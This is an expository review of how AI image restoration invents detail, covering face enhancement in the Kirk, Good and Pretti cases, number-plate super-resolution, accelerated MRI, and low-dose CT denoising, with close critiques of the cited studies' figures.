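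That competition shows that developers optimise for appearance. Ten teams restored 450 poor photographs, and the organisers ranked the teams by scores for how good the results looked. The winning team had used three of those scores as rewards in training. To check identity, the organisers used a face-recognition network to compare each output with the blurred input, because real photographs of this kind often have no sharp original. One team failed the check on 82 photographs, when the limit was ten, but had the highest mark on one of the quality scores. *LAFR* (2025), which uses a similar check, warns that it does not absolutely guarantee identity, because the input is degraded. Restoration software can pass the check by keeping the few features that survived the blur and inventing the rest.

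Other restorers reduce the drift by using extra photographs of the same person. *FaceMe* (2025) extracts features from any number of such photographs and uses them to guide a diffusion model. This works for family photographs, but in a criminal investigation the police would have to supply photographs of someone they already suspected, and the software would add that person's features to the evidence.

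### The Kirk, Good and Pretti images

After a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025, the FBI published grainy security-camera photographs of a man in a cap and sunglasses. Users of X asked Grok, the site's chatbot, to enhance them. According to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*, Grok produced an image of a different person, and after a further request it made the man look like Nicolás Maduro. DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared one altered picture with the original and showed that it had an added watch on the man's left wrist, a meaningless symbol in place of the emblem on his cap and a distorted flag on his shirt.

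After the Charlie Kirk shooting, the sheriff's office of Washington County, Utah, posted an altered picture on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect". It later added a note that AI appeared to have enhanced the picture but refused to delete the post, which people shared more than 1,000 times, according to FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*. On 12 September the authorities released a mugshot of the man they had arrested. People on TikTok and X compared it with altered pictures, noticed that the mouth, chin and nose were different, and concluded that the police were holding the wrong man.

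On 7 January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The agent's face was covered in a bystander's video, and X users asked Grok to remove the mask. Tuquero (2026) found in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* that the pictures that circulated gave him a complete face, and that in some versions he was smiling. Posts with these pictures wrongly named him as Steve or Steven Grove, and news organisations later identified him as someone else. People attacked the Facebook page of a Missouri gun-shop owner of that name, who had never been to Minnesota, and Meta removed his personal account. They also targeted the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who has the same name.

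It is unclear how much of this the invented face caused. Tuquero says the gun-shop owner does resemble the face, but NPR reported in *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* that it could not trace where the name came from. The publisher may have become a target only because he had the same name.

The third picture shows a scene rather than a portrait. Later in January, federal agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and someone used AI to enhance a blurry frame from a genuine video. In the enhanced version, a kneeling agent has no head or hands, a leg merges with a gun on the ground, and a boot looks like a jagged rock, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026). People shared it thousands of times. Officials already disagreed about whether Pretti had been brandishing a gun. The homeland security secretary said he had,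 while local authorities said that agents had taken his gun before they shot him. The software had made up the details of the hands and the gun in the enhanced picture.

### Sharpening a visible face and inventing a covered one

A photograph of a blurred chin still records some information about it, such as its average brightness and rough position. If a mask covers the chin, the photograph records almost nothing about it, so nearly any realistic chin is consistent with the image. Both problems can occur in one picture, as in the FBI photographs, where the man wore sunglasses and the camera recorded some information about his jaw but hardly any about his eyes.

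Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, measured how closely faces filled in by AI match the real ones. They used ArcFace, a face-recognition network that scores the similarity of two faces from −1 to 1. Two photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of different people of the same race and gender scored 0.04. The researchers then removed the lower half of faces and had chatbots fill it in. Compared with the originals, the results scored 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.52 for Gemini and 0.51 for Grok. For photographs of 91 US senators in real masks, the scores were 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.37 for Gemini. For one senator, 100 attempts with ChatGPT produced scores from 0.29 to 0.54.

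These scores are well above those of strangers, and the visible eyes and forehead probably explain much of the difference. Cooper and Farid did not score the masked photographs separately, so their figures don't show whether adding a lower face improved or worsened recognition. The senators are also famous, and the chatbots' training data may have included their faces.

### Match scores before and after restoration

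The largest reported gain from enhancement appears in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (Ugail, Alawar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from the University of Bradford and Dubai Police, damaged photographs of 3,000 people in seven ways, restored them with a diffusion model and compared them with a second photograph of the same person. Recognition rose from 29.1 to 84.5 per cent. For faces shrunk by a factor of three to six and enlarged again, it rose from 0 to 71.4 per cent.

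But they don't report how often restored faces matched strangers. That matters because a program that declared every pair of faces a match would score 100 per cent on pairs of the same person. The breakdown by type of damage is also odd, because every percentage is a multiple of 1/21. Running 21 trials per type would produce that pattern, but running 3,000 would be very unlikely to.

Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, built line-ups from a collection of 491,414 photographs. Each line-up had one photograph of the right person and five of the most similar faces, and the recognition network succeeded if it ranked the right person first. The researchers then altered the photographs with programs that turn a head to face the camera, and in some tests sharpened the result with CodeFormer.

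| Treatment of the line-up photographs | ArcFace correct | FaceNet correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| Turned to the front by a GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| Turned by the GAN, then sharpened | 77.8% | 68.7% |
| Turned with a 3D model | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| Turned with the 3D model, then sharpened | 56.6% | 46.4% |

Every treatment made both ArcFace and FaceNet less accurate, but most of the loss came from turning the head. Sharpening the GAN's output lowered ArcFace's accuracy by 2.6 points and raised FaceNet's by 10, so a restorer's effect depends on the recognition network that follows it.

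Norman and Farid also report that ArcFace reached 92.8 per cent accuracy when they restored only the line-ups that a classifier predicted it would get wrong. That figure looks too high for the classifier they describe. Restoring all the failed line-ups corrected 31.9 per cent of them, and 89.5 + 0.319 × 10.5 is about 92.8, which is the accuracy they would get if they knew every failure in advance. In the test of the classifier itself, restoration corrected 221 of the 48,965 line-ups and made 31 correct ones wrong, a net gain of about 0.4 percentage points.

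Restoration software preserves a person's identity less well as the enlargement grows. *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting* (2025) found that for many existing restorers at sixteenfold enlargement, a recognition program accepted fewer than half of the outputs as the right person.

There is less evidence on how restoration affects different groups. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) tested recognition on faces reduced to 56, 28, 14 and 7 pixels and enlarged without a learned restorer. Recognition was most accurate for Caucasian faces and least accurate for African ones, and training the network on small faces did not consistently narrow the gap. General image editors can also add bias. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), Seo, Hong and colleagues prompted three editors to show people in various jobs and situations.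 The editors lightened the skin in 72 to 75 per cent of the results for Indian and Black people and in 44 per cent for White people. AI models scored the results, and human raters saw the same pattern but less lightening. By contrast, *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found little or no bias by gender or skin tone in how most editors carried out most requests, but found some in unrequested changes.

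None of these experiments compared each group's false matches before and after restoration. Norman and Farid say the effect on different groups still needs its own study.

### Number plates

A number plate is easier to score than a face, because each character is either right or wrong. In *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (2025), a reading program got every character right on 85.2 per cent of sharp plates and 2.2 per cent of blurred ones. With super-resolution and a vote over five images of each plate, it got every character right on up to 42.3 per cent of the blurred plates, and at least five right on up to 77.1 per cent. More than half of the blurred plates still had at least one wrong character, which is enough to point to another car.

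A program can also leave a doubtful character blank. *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble* (Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan, 2026) describes an entry to a competition that awarded 2 points for a correct character, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a blank. Under these rules, a guess scores better on average than a blank when its chance of being right is above one third. The program therefore guessed whenever its confidence exceeded 0.33, so it would print some characters that were more likely to be wrong than right. In police work, a wrong character can bring an innocent driver under suspicion, so the penalty for one should be much higher.

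### Enhanced images as investigative leads

Police software compares an unknown face, called the probe, with a gallery of named photographs, and an examiner selects a lead from the candidates, as *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) explains. The argument for enhancing the probe is that a lead does not have to be proof. If the original is too blurred to match anyone, a restored version might bring the right person into the list, and detectives can then look for independent evidence. A partly correct number plate can narrow a search in the same way. Using an enhanced image to find leads is more modest than showing it to a jury, which a Washington state court refused to allow in *State v. Puloka*.

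A lead is less useful when the search also returns many innocent people. With its threshold set to accept one stranger in 10,000, ArcFace missed 28.6 per cent of the senators whose masks the chatbots had removed. At one in a million, it missed 52.3 per cent. In a gallery of ten million people, the first setting would return about 1,000 strangers and the second about ten. These estimates may be optimistic, because Cooper and Farid set the thresholds with ordinary photographs, and invented faces may resemble strangers more often.

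The strangers at the top of the list of candidate matches will also look convincing. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) notes that larger galleries produce closer lookalikes. Human review is an uneven safeguard, since *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) finds that its success depends on the recognition algorithm and how strict its settings are.

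Publishing an enhanced face can also misdirect an investigation. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, told FOX 13 News that the false pictures in the Kirk case could send the FBI after the wrong people. He also thought that people who knew the real suspect might not call the police if the picture did not look like him. Bueermann rejected the comparison with a police sketch, and there is good reason to agree. A sketch records what a witness remembers, while the invented parts of an enhanced face come from photographs of other people. The enhanced face also looks like a photograph, so the public has less reason to treat it as approximate. If a face search using the enhanced image returns a suspect, and a witness who has seen that image picks the same person out of a line-up, the two identifications may seem to confirm each other even though both come from the same invented details.

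Enhancing a face from several video frames is safer than using only one. As a person moves, the camera averages slightly different parts of the face into each pixel, so several frames together contain information that a single frame lacks. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) combines frames in this way and reports better recognition than earlier methods, but the method still relies on a diffusion model to fill in whatever the frames do not determine.

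Police could test whether restoration helps them by running searches in which the right person is sometimes absent from the gallery. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) does this with degraded synthetic faces, comparing each with a gallery of 167 and counting both missed and false matches. Running such a test on the same images with and without restoration would show how many more innocent people the search flags for each additional correct lead.

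## Lost and invented lesions in accelerated MRI

MRI researchers can often check a reconstructed image against a full scan, whereas police rarely have a sharp photograph of the face they are trying to restore. A scanner can collect a complete set of data if the patient lies still for long enough. Researchers can then discard part of the data to mimic a faster scan, have a network make up for the loss, and compare the result with the full scan. If a lesion is missing from the result, the network may have removed it. But the faster scan may also have failed to record the lesion properly, in which case it would be missing even if no network were used.

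### What an accelerated scan leaves out

An MRI scanner measures the strengths of the wave patterns that make up an image, and these measurements are arranged in a grid called k-space. Broad waves, near the centre of the grid, determine the tissue's overall brightness and contrast. Narrow waves, towards the edge, determine sharp boundaries and small features. The scanner fills the grid line by line at a rate fixed by its hardware, so the main way to shorten a scan is to collect fewer lines.

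The acceleration factor is the amount of data in a full scan divided by the amount the accelerated scan collects. If a full scan has 320 lines, a fourfold scan has 80 and an eightfold scan has 40. The choice of lines also matters because the outer lines carry the fine detail. Van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, took a fifth of their lines from the centre of the grid and the rest from the outer part. With the same split, an eightfold scan would include 8 central lines and 32 of the other 312, so about nine in ten of the outer lines would be missing.

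Skipping lines at regular intervals makes shifted copies of the head overlap in the image, four of them in a fourfold scan. Scanners separate the copies by using several receiver coils, each of which picks up nearby tissue more strongly than distant tissue. Suppose two points overlap, with true values of 10 and 30. One coil registers the first point at full strength and the second at half strength, so it reads 25. A coil on the other side does the reverse and reads 35. Both true values can be calculated from these two readings.

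This technique, called parallel imaging, works less well where the coils have similar sensitivities. If each coil registers its weaker point at nine tenths of full strength, the readings are 37 and 39. In principle they still determine both values, but an error of 1 in the first reading now changes the first value by about 5 instead of 1.3. Several coils therefore make the null space smaller than the number of missing lines suggests, but they leave some regions very noisy, and the prior has the most influence there.

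Hospitals can also shorten scans by averaging fewer repeated measurements or using coarser pixels. Some people calculate the acceleration factor from the total time saved, so a "fourfold" scan may be noisier or coarser rather than missing three quarters of its lines.

### Where the network enters

Some networks work on the raw data and others on the finished image. Siemens Healthineers says its Deep Resolve software usually works in two steps. The first removes noise, and one option for this step, Deep Resolve Boost, uses the raw data throughout. Another network, Deep Resolve Sharp, then increases the resolution.

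Zeller writes in *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, a guide from the manufacturer, that the company trained Boost to remove noise but also built in data consistency. To satisfy both requirements, the software tends to smooth regions that a conventional method would leave very noisy. Zeller warns that this smoothness can mislead radiologists who learned to read conventional images. In the example with two similar coils, a conventional image would look grainy at the two points, so the reader could see that the values there were unreliable. The values in a smooth image may be just as uncertain, but the reader would not see any grain.

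A network that works on finished images can't check its output against the raw data, but the hospital can keep the input image, so a radiologist who doubts a feature can compare the two. When the network is part of the scanner's software, the hospital may have no access to an image made without it. In both cases, there is usually no full scan to consult, because the fast scan has replaced it.

### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

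In 2020, Facebook AI Research and New York University ran a public competition to reconstruct brain images from incomplete scans, described in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2021). The organisers had 7,299 complete brain scans and withheld the full data for 894. They removed lines of data from those 894 by computer to simulate fourfold and eightfold acceleration, and competitors reconstructed the images. A third track used fourfold scans from GE and Philips machines, but competitors could train their networks only on Siemens scans.

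Eight groups submitted 19 entries. In each track, six radiologists compared the three entries with the highest SSIM against the full scans in six cases and ranked the entries by how well they showed the disease. The organisers chose subtler disease for the fourfold track than for the eightfold one, so the comparison between tracks probably understates the harm from higher acceleration.

The AIRS Medical team won all three tracks. Its average SSIM was 0.964 at fourfold acceleration and 0.952 at eightfold, a drop of only 0.012. The radiologists saw a much larger difference. At fourfold they sometimes struggled to tell the three best entries apart, but at eightfold several radiologists said none of the images would be acceptable.

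Muckley and colleagues published three examples of false structure. At fourfold acceleration, a network from the Neurospin team added a false blood vessel. At eightfold, a network from the ATB team added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and it blurred the edge of a tumour. In the track with unfamiliar scanners, a network from the ResoNNance team added a false vessel or sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface). The radiologists also noticed that some networks had made an abnormality look like normal anatomy.

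The images with false structure had high SSIM scores. SSIM compares two images in small windows and averages the results, so a small false detail has little effect. A 320 by 320 pixel image has about 100,000 windows. If a false vessel reduced the score in 300 of them from 1 to 0, the average would fall by only 0.003. Another team, HungryGrads, lost about 0.3, a hundred times as much, for a medically unimportant difference. Its network made the air around the head almost perfectly black, while the reference images contained noise there.

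SSIM still predicted the radiologists' preferences. In 16 of the 18 cases, they gave their best ranking to the finalist with the highest SSIM. A score can therefore be useful for choosing between networks without showing that a particular image is safe to read.

The false vessel at fourfold acceleration may have started with the scan rather than the network. Muckley and colleagues suggest that the patient's surgical staples disturbed the magnetic field. Metal often leaves a distorted patch in an MRI image, and the full scan shows such a patch as an obvious artifact. The network seems to have made it look like a vessel, so it could no longer be recognised as an artifact. In at least one image, Muckley and colleagues saw signs that a network had created an artifact itself and then turned it into normal-looking anatomy.

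Unfamiliar scanners caused other problems. The GE machines automatically discarded some of the extra readings that Siemens and Philips machines keep in their files. In the organisers' experience, this difference alone can lower a network's SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 unless engineers adjust for it. Most networks did better on the Philips scans, whose files were more like the training data.

Nobody counted the false structures in the competition, and the organisers knew of no automatic way to do so, so the results do not give a rate of hallucination. The networks are also six years old, and the competitors worked with scans from which a computer had removed data, rather than scans that had actually been faster. But two of the three published examples came from fourfold acceleration, so false structure can occur without high acceleration.

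### What an eightfold scan can hide

Iagaru and colleagues used the public fastMRI data to test which kinds of detail a scan accelerated eightfold misses. They took a detail from one person's brain scan, kept only the part that would leave almost no trace in the measurements, and pasted it into another person's scan. Blood vessels and a pineal cyst (a fluid-filled sac near the centre of the brain) still looked realistic after this treatment. A U-Net produced nearly the same image with and without the cyst, so it would have missed this cyst in a patient who had it.

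A data-consistent network could not have completely removed a larger mass, because the measurements captured much of it and the part they missed no longer looked like the original mass. This is expected because a large object depends heavily on the broad waves at the centre of k-space, which accelerated scans usually keep. Radmanesh and colleagues (2022) found that disease in brain scans mostly disappeared only above 24-fold acceleration, but the result for the cyst suggests that this limit depends on the size of the lesion.

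Iagaru and colleagues simulated a single receiver coil, so their scan captured less information than a real one with several coils would. They also searched more than 16,500 real brain slices for two different images whose measurements were too similar to distinguish, and found no such pair. Those slices represent only a small fraction of possible brains. Still, the researchers built the ambiguous images themselves, so the experiment shows that a small lesion can disappear in this way but not how often it happens.

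### Image quality and cancer detection in prostate scans

To separate the network's errors from those of the fast scan, researchers need three images of the same patient: one from the full scan, one from the fast scan without the network and one from the fast scan with it. The first two differ because of the fast scan, and the last two differ because of the network. Van Lohuizen and colleagues made all three for 306 test patients.

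The researchers started from the finished prostate images of 1,535 patients at three Dutch hospitals, in which radiologists had outlined every lesion likely to be a significant cancer. They converted the images into simulated k-space, removed lines and trained a U-Net to restore the images. A second network, trained on the full scans, then searched each version for cancer. They scored it by the share of lesions it found with between 0.1 and 2.5 false alarms allowed per patient.

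| Image | SSIM against the full scan | Cancer detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 1 | 1.58 |
| Fourfold, without the U-Net | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| Fourfold, with the U-Net | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Eightfold, without the U-Net | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Eightfold, with the U-Net | 0.67 | 1.12 |

The rise in SSIM and the fall in cancer detection are measured against different baselines. The U-Net raised SSIM relative to the fast scan without it, whereas detection fell relative to the full scan, and all of that loss was present before the U-Net was applied. At fourfold acceleration, the missing lines lowered the detection score by 0.29, and the U-Net recovered 0.04. At eightfold, they lowered it by 0.63, and the U-Net recovered 0.17. Neither recovery was statistically significant (p = 0.37 and 0.067).

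The study shows that a picture can look much better while hardly becoming more useful. At fourfold acceleration, the U-Net closed about 31 per cent of the gap in SSIM but only 14 per cent of the gap in detection. Part of the reason may be that van Lohuizen and colleagues trained it to maximise SSIM. The study does not show that the U-Net made cancer harder to find overall.

When one counts patients instead of lesions, the loss at fourfold acceleration appears as false alarms. At the threshold that van Lohuizen and colleagues chose, the detection network flagged 84 per cent of patients with a likely cancer in both the full and the accelerated scans. But it also wrongly flagged 46 per cent of patients without one in the accelerated scans, up from 25 per cent in the full scans.

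Errors can also cancel out in an average, because a network might restore some lesions and remove others. Van Lohuizen and colleagues show one fourfold image in which a slight break in brightness led the detection network to mark a lesion it had not marked in the full scan. In another, the detection network missed a lesion it had found in the full scan. They call both hallucinations of the reconstruction. However, they compared the full scan with the restored fast scan, which does not show whether the U-Net or the missing lines caused the change.

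The detection network may have made the problem look worse than it is. Van Lohuizen and colleagues did not retrain it on accelerated images because, they argued, hospitals do not retrain radiologists for each new technique. But unlike this network, radiologists can get used to a new kind of image.

To check whether the detection network's results changed for the same reasons as a person's judgement, the researchers gave one experienced radiologist 30 pairs of full and accelerated images. In half of the pairs, the network's results had differed most between the two images, and in the other half they had differed least. This selection should have made agreement easier, but the radiologist's judgements agreed only weakly with the network's results, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.2 at fourfold acceleration and 0.4 at eightfold. The confidence interval at fourfold ran from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the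 agreement there may have been no better than chance. The detection scores are therefore better evidence of what software would miss than of what a radiologist would miss.

The study also provides little evidence about commercial products, because its U-Net worked on finished images with no check against raw data, and the simulated scans used only one coil.

### New artifacts with Deep Resolve Boost

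Hakim, Rohner and colleagues (2026) compared standard brain scans with faster ones reconstructed by Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product. Their abstract, which Iagaru and colleagues quote, reports that image quality was unchanged or better in 95.7 per cent of sequences, the individual types of scan within an MRI examination. But 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences had new artifacts, and existing artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3 per cent.

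If these percentages refer to the same set of sequences, at least 80.5 per cent of the sequences had both a new artifact and overall quality as good as or better than the standard scan. A reader's high rating for quality therefore does not mean that everything in the image is real.

Iagaru and colleagues cite the figures as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare, but the figures don't support that claim, because 84.8 per cent is the rate for new artifacts of every kind. That would include a faint band across the image, which no radiologist would mistake for a tumour. The rate of artifacts that mimic disease could be much lower, and it can't be calculated from the percentages. The sample size can't be calculated from them either. The smallest number of sequences that would produce both artifact percentages is 33, with 28 and 9 affected, but many larger numbers would also fit.

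Some of the artifacts resembled disease. Hakim and colleagues show scans of two patients in which the accelerated images were less noisy and looked slightly better overall than the standard ones. In both patients, the accelerated images also showed new abnormal-looking signal in the temporal lobes that could have passed for a lesion. Other sequences from the same examinations, including detailed 3D images, showed that there was no lesion.

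Hakim and colleagues also found that the accelerated images showed some structures less clearly, including the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum. New artifacts were common in the brainstem and deep grey matter. These regions are far from the coils, so parallel imaging tends to be noisiest there, and according to Zeller the software also smooths them most. That may explain the pattern, but the comparison changed both the scan and the reconstruction, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

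*Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* isolated the effect of reconstruction in breast MRI by comparing Deep Resolve Boost and Sharp with a conventional method on the same raw data. The networks reduced noise, and readers found features more conspicuous, although the measured contrast hardly changed. This is good evidence that the software can improve a scan of normal length, but the study did not test scans that collect less data.

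*Deep Learning Enhances Fast Brain MRI* reports on 350 patients who had both conventional brain images and quick ones from NeuroMix, another fast protocol. A network improved the quick images, but some artifacts remained. A network can therefore leave a fast scan's errors in place as well as add its own.

### Metastases that vanished and returned

In one case, a standard brain scan showed several tiny spots that were probably metastases. The spots were missing from the next scan, which the hospital accelerated with a commercial tool, and a doctor might have concluded that treatment was working. A later standard scan showed the same spots again. The radiologists had ruled out the position and angle of the slices as the cause of the difference.

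The accelerated scan probably contributed to the spots' disappearance, but the case does not show that the network erased them. The scan may have recorded the spots too weakly for any reconstruction method to show them. Reconstructing an image from the same scan without the network could have settled the question.

The opposite error occurred in another patient, whose accelerated lower-spine scan showed an irregular signal inside the sac around the nerves that could have been a tumour. A standard scan a few days later was normal. Here the faster scan itself is a plausible cause, because a shorter interval between radio pulses gives fluid less time to recover its signal, and different timing can also change how moving spinal fluid appears. Either effect could produce a false signal without the learned prior contributing.

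Other lesions only become fainter. One patient's standard brain scan took 3 minutes 38 seconds and showed several small bright lesions in the white matter. A scan with a commercial tool took 45 seconds, about a fifth as long, and still showed the lesions, but they were easier to overlook.

The clearest example of a network's own error comes from an experimental super-resolution tool that was never sold. Researchers applied it to images from an old-fashioned, low-field scanner. The output had better contrast between grey and white matter, and a false lesion in the left frontal lobe. One small fluid-filled space around a blood vessel had grown, and a smaller one next to it had disappeared. The tool must have made these changes, because the images before and after came from the same scan. But the researchers had pushed it far beyond the scanner's real resolution, so the result does not indicate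 how approved products behave.

Lemaire, Raboutet and colleagues (2024) tested the detection of metastases more systematically, using a commercial tool and 33 patients with a total of 94 brain metastases. They reported five missed metastases, which would mean a sensitivity of 94.7 per cent, but gave the sensitivity as 92 per cent. No whole number out of 94 rounds to 92 per cent, so that figure may be an average over several readers or patients. The lesions most likely to be missed were smaller than 4 millimetres and took up little contrast agent.

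That study also used an unusual protocol for its fast scan, lowering the resolution in two directions although lowering it in one of them saves no time. Some metastases may therefore have been missed because the fast scan was badly chosen, not because of the network. A missed metastasis may leave a patient untreated if it is the only one, but may change little if the patient is already known to have ten others.

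### How rare the errors are at two- to fourfold acceleration

Most commercial tools work at two- to fourfold acceleration, where hallucinations are arguably rare. Reports of them from approved products at recommended settings are scarce. Radiologists also look at several slices and several kinds of image, and they tend to suspect an artifact when a feature appears in only one. They had similar fears about earlier methods of reconstructing incomplete scans, but those methods are now routine.

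The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 27 of 93 published studies of approved tools clearly examined small lesions, which are the most likely to disappear. Comparing images is also much better for detecting invented lesions than lost ones. The false signal in the two patients' temporal lobes was visible, so it could be checked against other images. If a network removes a metastasis, nothing on the image prompts the radiologist to look for it on other images.

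Some favourable trials could not have detected the problem. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans*, Mandel, Hiremath and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial tool at up to fourfold acceleration on 18 healthy volunteers and on selected fastMRI scans that showed disease. Scans of healthy volunteers can reveal invented lesions but not lost ones, because the volunteers have no lesions. Even if a tool invented nothing in 18 people, the true rate of invented lesions could still be as high as 15 per cent.

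Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, looked for real lesions in 47 patients. Super-resolution helped readers find metastases, but the study compared it with another learned reconstruction, so both methods may have missed lesions that a conventional image would have shown. Trials such as Lyo, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, support shorter scans, but most of the accelerated sequences with new artifacts also preserved image quality.

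Frequent and serious hallucination at two- to fourfold acceleration seems unlikely, since radiologists who use these tools every day would probably have noticed many false tumours. The evidence that lesions are rarely lost is much weaker. Suppose a tool removed or invented an important lesion in one scan out of 500. A trial with 47 patients would have only a 9 per cent chance of including at least one such error, while a hospital that performed 10,000 such scans a year would have about 20 errors annually.

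## False structure in CT, nuclear medicine and virtual staining

A low-dose CT scan usually takes all its measurements but uses fewer X-ray photons, so the network has to remove noise rather than fill in missing measurements, as it does in accelerated MRI. In nuclear medicine, networks also denoise scans, and some generate a type of scan that the patient never had. In virtual staining, a network colours an image of unstained tissue to look as if it had been dyed.

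### How denoising changes a CT image

The number of photons that reach a CT detector varies randomly, and the relative variation grows as fewer photons arrive. Cutting the dose to 36 per cent of normal makes this noise about 1.7 times as strong. The noise matters most for low-contrast lesions, such as many liver metastases, which absorb X-rays almost as strongly as the tissue around them. CT images express absorption in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. A low-contrast lesion may differ from its surroundings by only a few tens of units.

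Filtered back projection, the oldest standard method, calculates the image directly from the readings and leaves a fine grain. Iterative methods remove much of the grain but can leave broader blotches, which are easier to confuse with a lesion. Networks learn from pairs of low-dose and high-dose images. Many of them estimate the noise, which the software then subtracts. If that estimate includes part of a faint lesion, the subtraction makes the lesion fainter.

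Minimising pixel error blurs the image, so engineers often add penalties that favour natural texture, sometimes using a GAN's discriminator, according to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Qurashi, 2026). The image may then have the grain of a high-dose scan, but this grain does not indicate how noisy the measurements were.

### Why a better signal-to-noise ratio need not reveal more lesions

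Researchers often measure the signal-to-noise ratio of a liver scan by dividing the average brightness of a patch of healthy liver by the variation between its pixels, so lesions don't affect the result.

Suppose a lesion covers 4 by 4 pixels and differs from the liver by 10 HU, and each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 HU. The average over the lesion's 16 pixels has a standard deviation of 5 HU, so the lesion stands out by 2 standard deviations. If software then replaces every block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average, the noise in each pixel falls to 10 HU and the per-pixel signal-to-noise ratio doubles. But the average over the 16 pixels does not change, so the lesion still stands out by 2 standard deviations.

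The averaging makes a smaller lesion harder to see. If the lesion covers one pixel and differs from the liver by 40 HU, it also stands out by 2 standard deviations at first. After the averaging, its contrast and the noise are both 10 HU, so it stands out by only 1 standard deviation.

*Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (2021) notes that no processing can improve the performance of an ideal observer, who already uses all the information in the image. But denoising may still help a radiologist, who is not an ideal observer.

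### Small lesions in phantoms and patients

Denoising did help readers in a test with a phantom, a model abdomen containing liver lesions about 4 to 8 millimetres wide. In *Low-contrast detectability and potential for radiation dose reduction*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2022) showed twenty readers pairs of scans of the phantom, and the readers picked the image that contained lesions. At a dose of 10 milligrays, the strongest setting of GE's TrueFidelity network raised the share of correct choices by 9.8 percentage points over an iterative method. The researchers estimated from a curve fitted to the results that the network could match the iterative method with 42 per cent less radiation.

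Many of the same researchers then tested the software on 44 patients with known liver metastases. In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) scanned each patient three times after one injection of contrast agent, at average doses of 14.2, 7.8 and 5.1 mGy. They reconstructed every scan with both the iterative method and the network, so any difference between a scan's two images came from the software. Two radiologists searched the images for lesions, and a third used the standard-dose scans and the patients' earlier and later examinations to determine which lesions were real.

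| Dose and reconstruction | Signal-to-noise ratio in the liver | Lesions of 10 mm or less found, out of 233 | False alarms, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, iterative | 11.6 | 185 | 25 |
| Standard, network | 18.6 | 184 | 21 |
| 54%, iterative | 9.2 | 130 | 15 |
| 54%, network | 15.3 | 128 | 18 |
| 36%, iterative | 8.0 | 102 | 24 |
| 36%, network | 14.0 | 105 | 20 |

At the lowest dose, the network's images had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the standard-dose iterative images, but the radiologists found 80 fewer small lesions in them. They found about as few in the iterative images of the same low-dose scans, so the lower dose, rather than the network, caused the loss. The network also did not noticeably increase false alarms. The danger in this study was that a clean image could hide how many lesions were missed because of the lower dose.

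The comparison between doses may have favoured the standard-dose scans, because the reference radiologist relied partly on them. The reduced-dose scans were also taken slightly later, when the liver was about 6 HU less bright. But detection fell further between the two reduced doses, whose order varied from patient to patient, so the delay is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

The phantom study had suggested that the network could compensate for a 42 per cent dose reduction, but in the patients it did not compensate for a reduction of 46 per cent. The phantom's lesions lay in a uniform background, and the readers knew that one of the two images contained a lesion. With patients, radiologists have to search a whole liver, where vessels and bile ducts can resemble lesions.

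A more realistic phantom gave a more favourable result. Bellmann, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, printed copies of a patient's neck, most of them with one lesion 1 centimetre wide and 30 HU darker than its surroundings. They measured how well 13 readers separated images with a lesion from images without one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.724 with Canon's network, 0.696 with an iterative method and 0.671 with filtered back projection. With the network, the score was almost the same at a dose of 0.5 mGy as at 5.2 mGy.

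Lesion size may explain why this result differs from the liver study's. Among patients' lesions larger than 10 millimetres, the radiologists found 104 of 115 with the standard iterative images and 100 with the network at the lowest dose. The neck phantoms also had only one anatomy and one kind of lesion, so they provide little evidence about smaller or less regular lesions.

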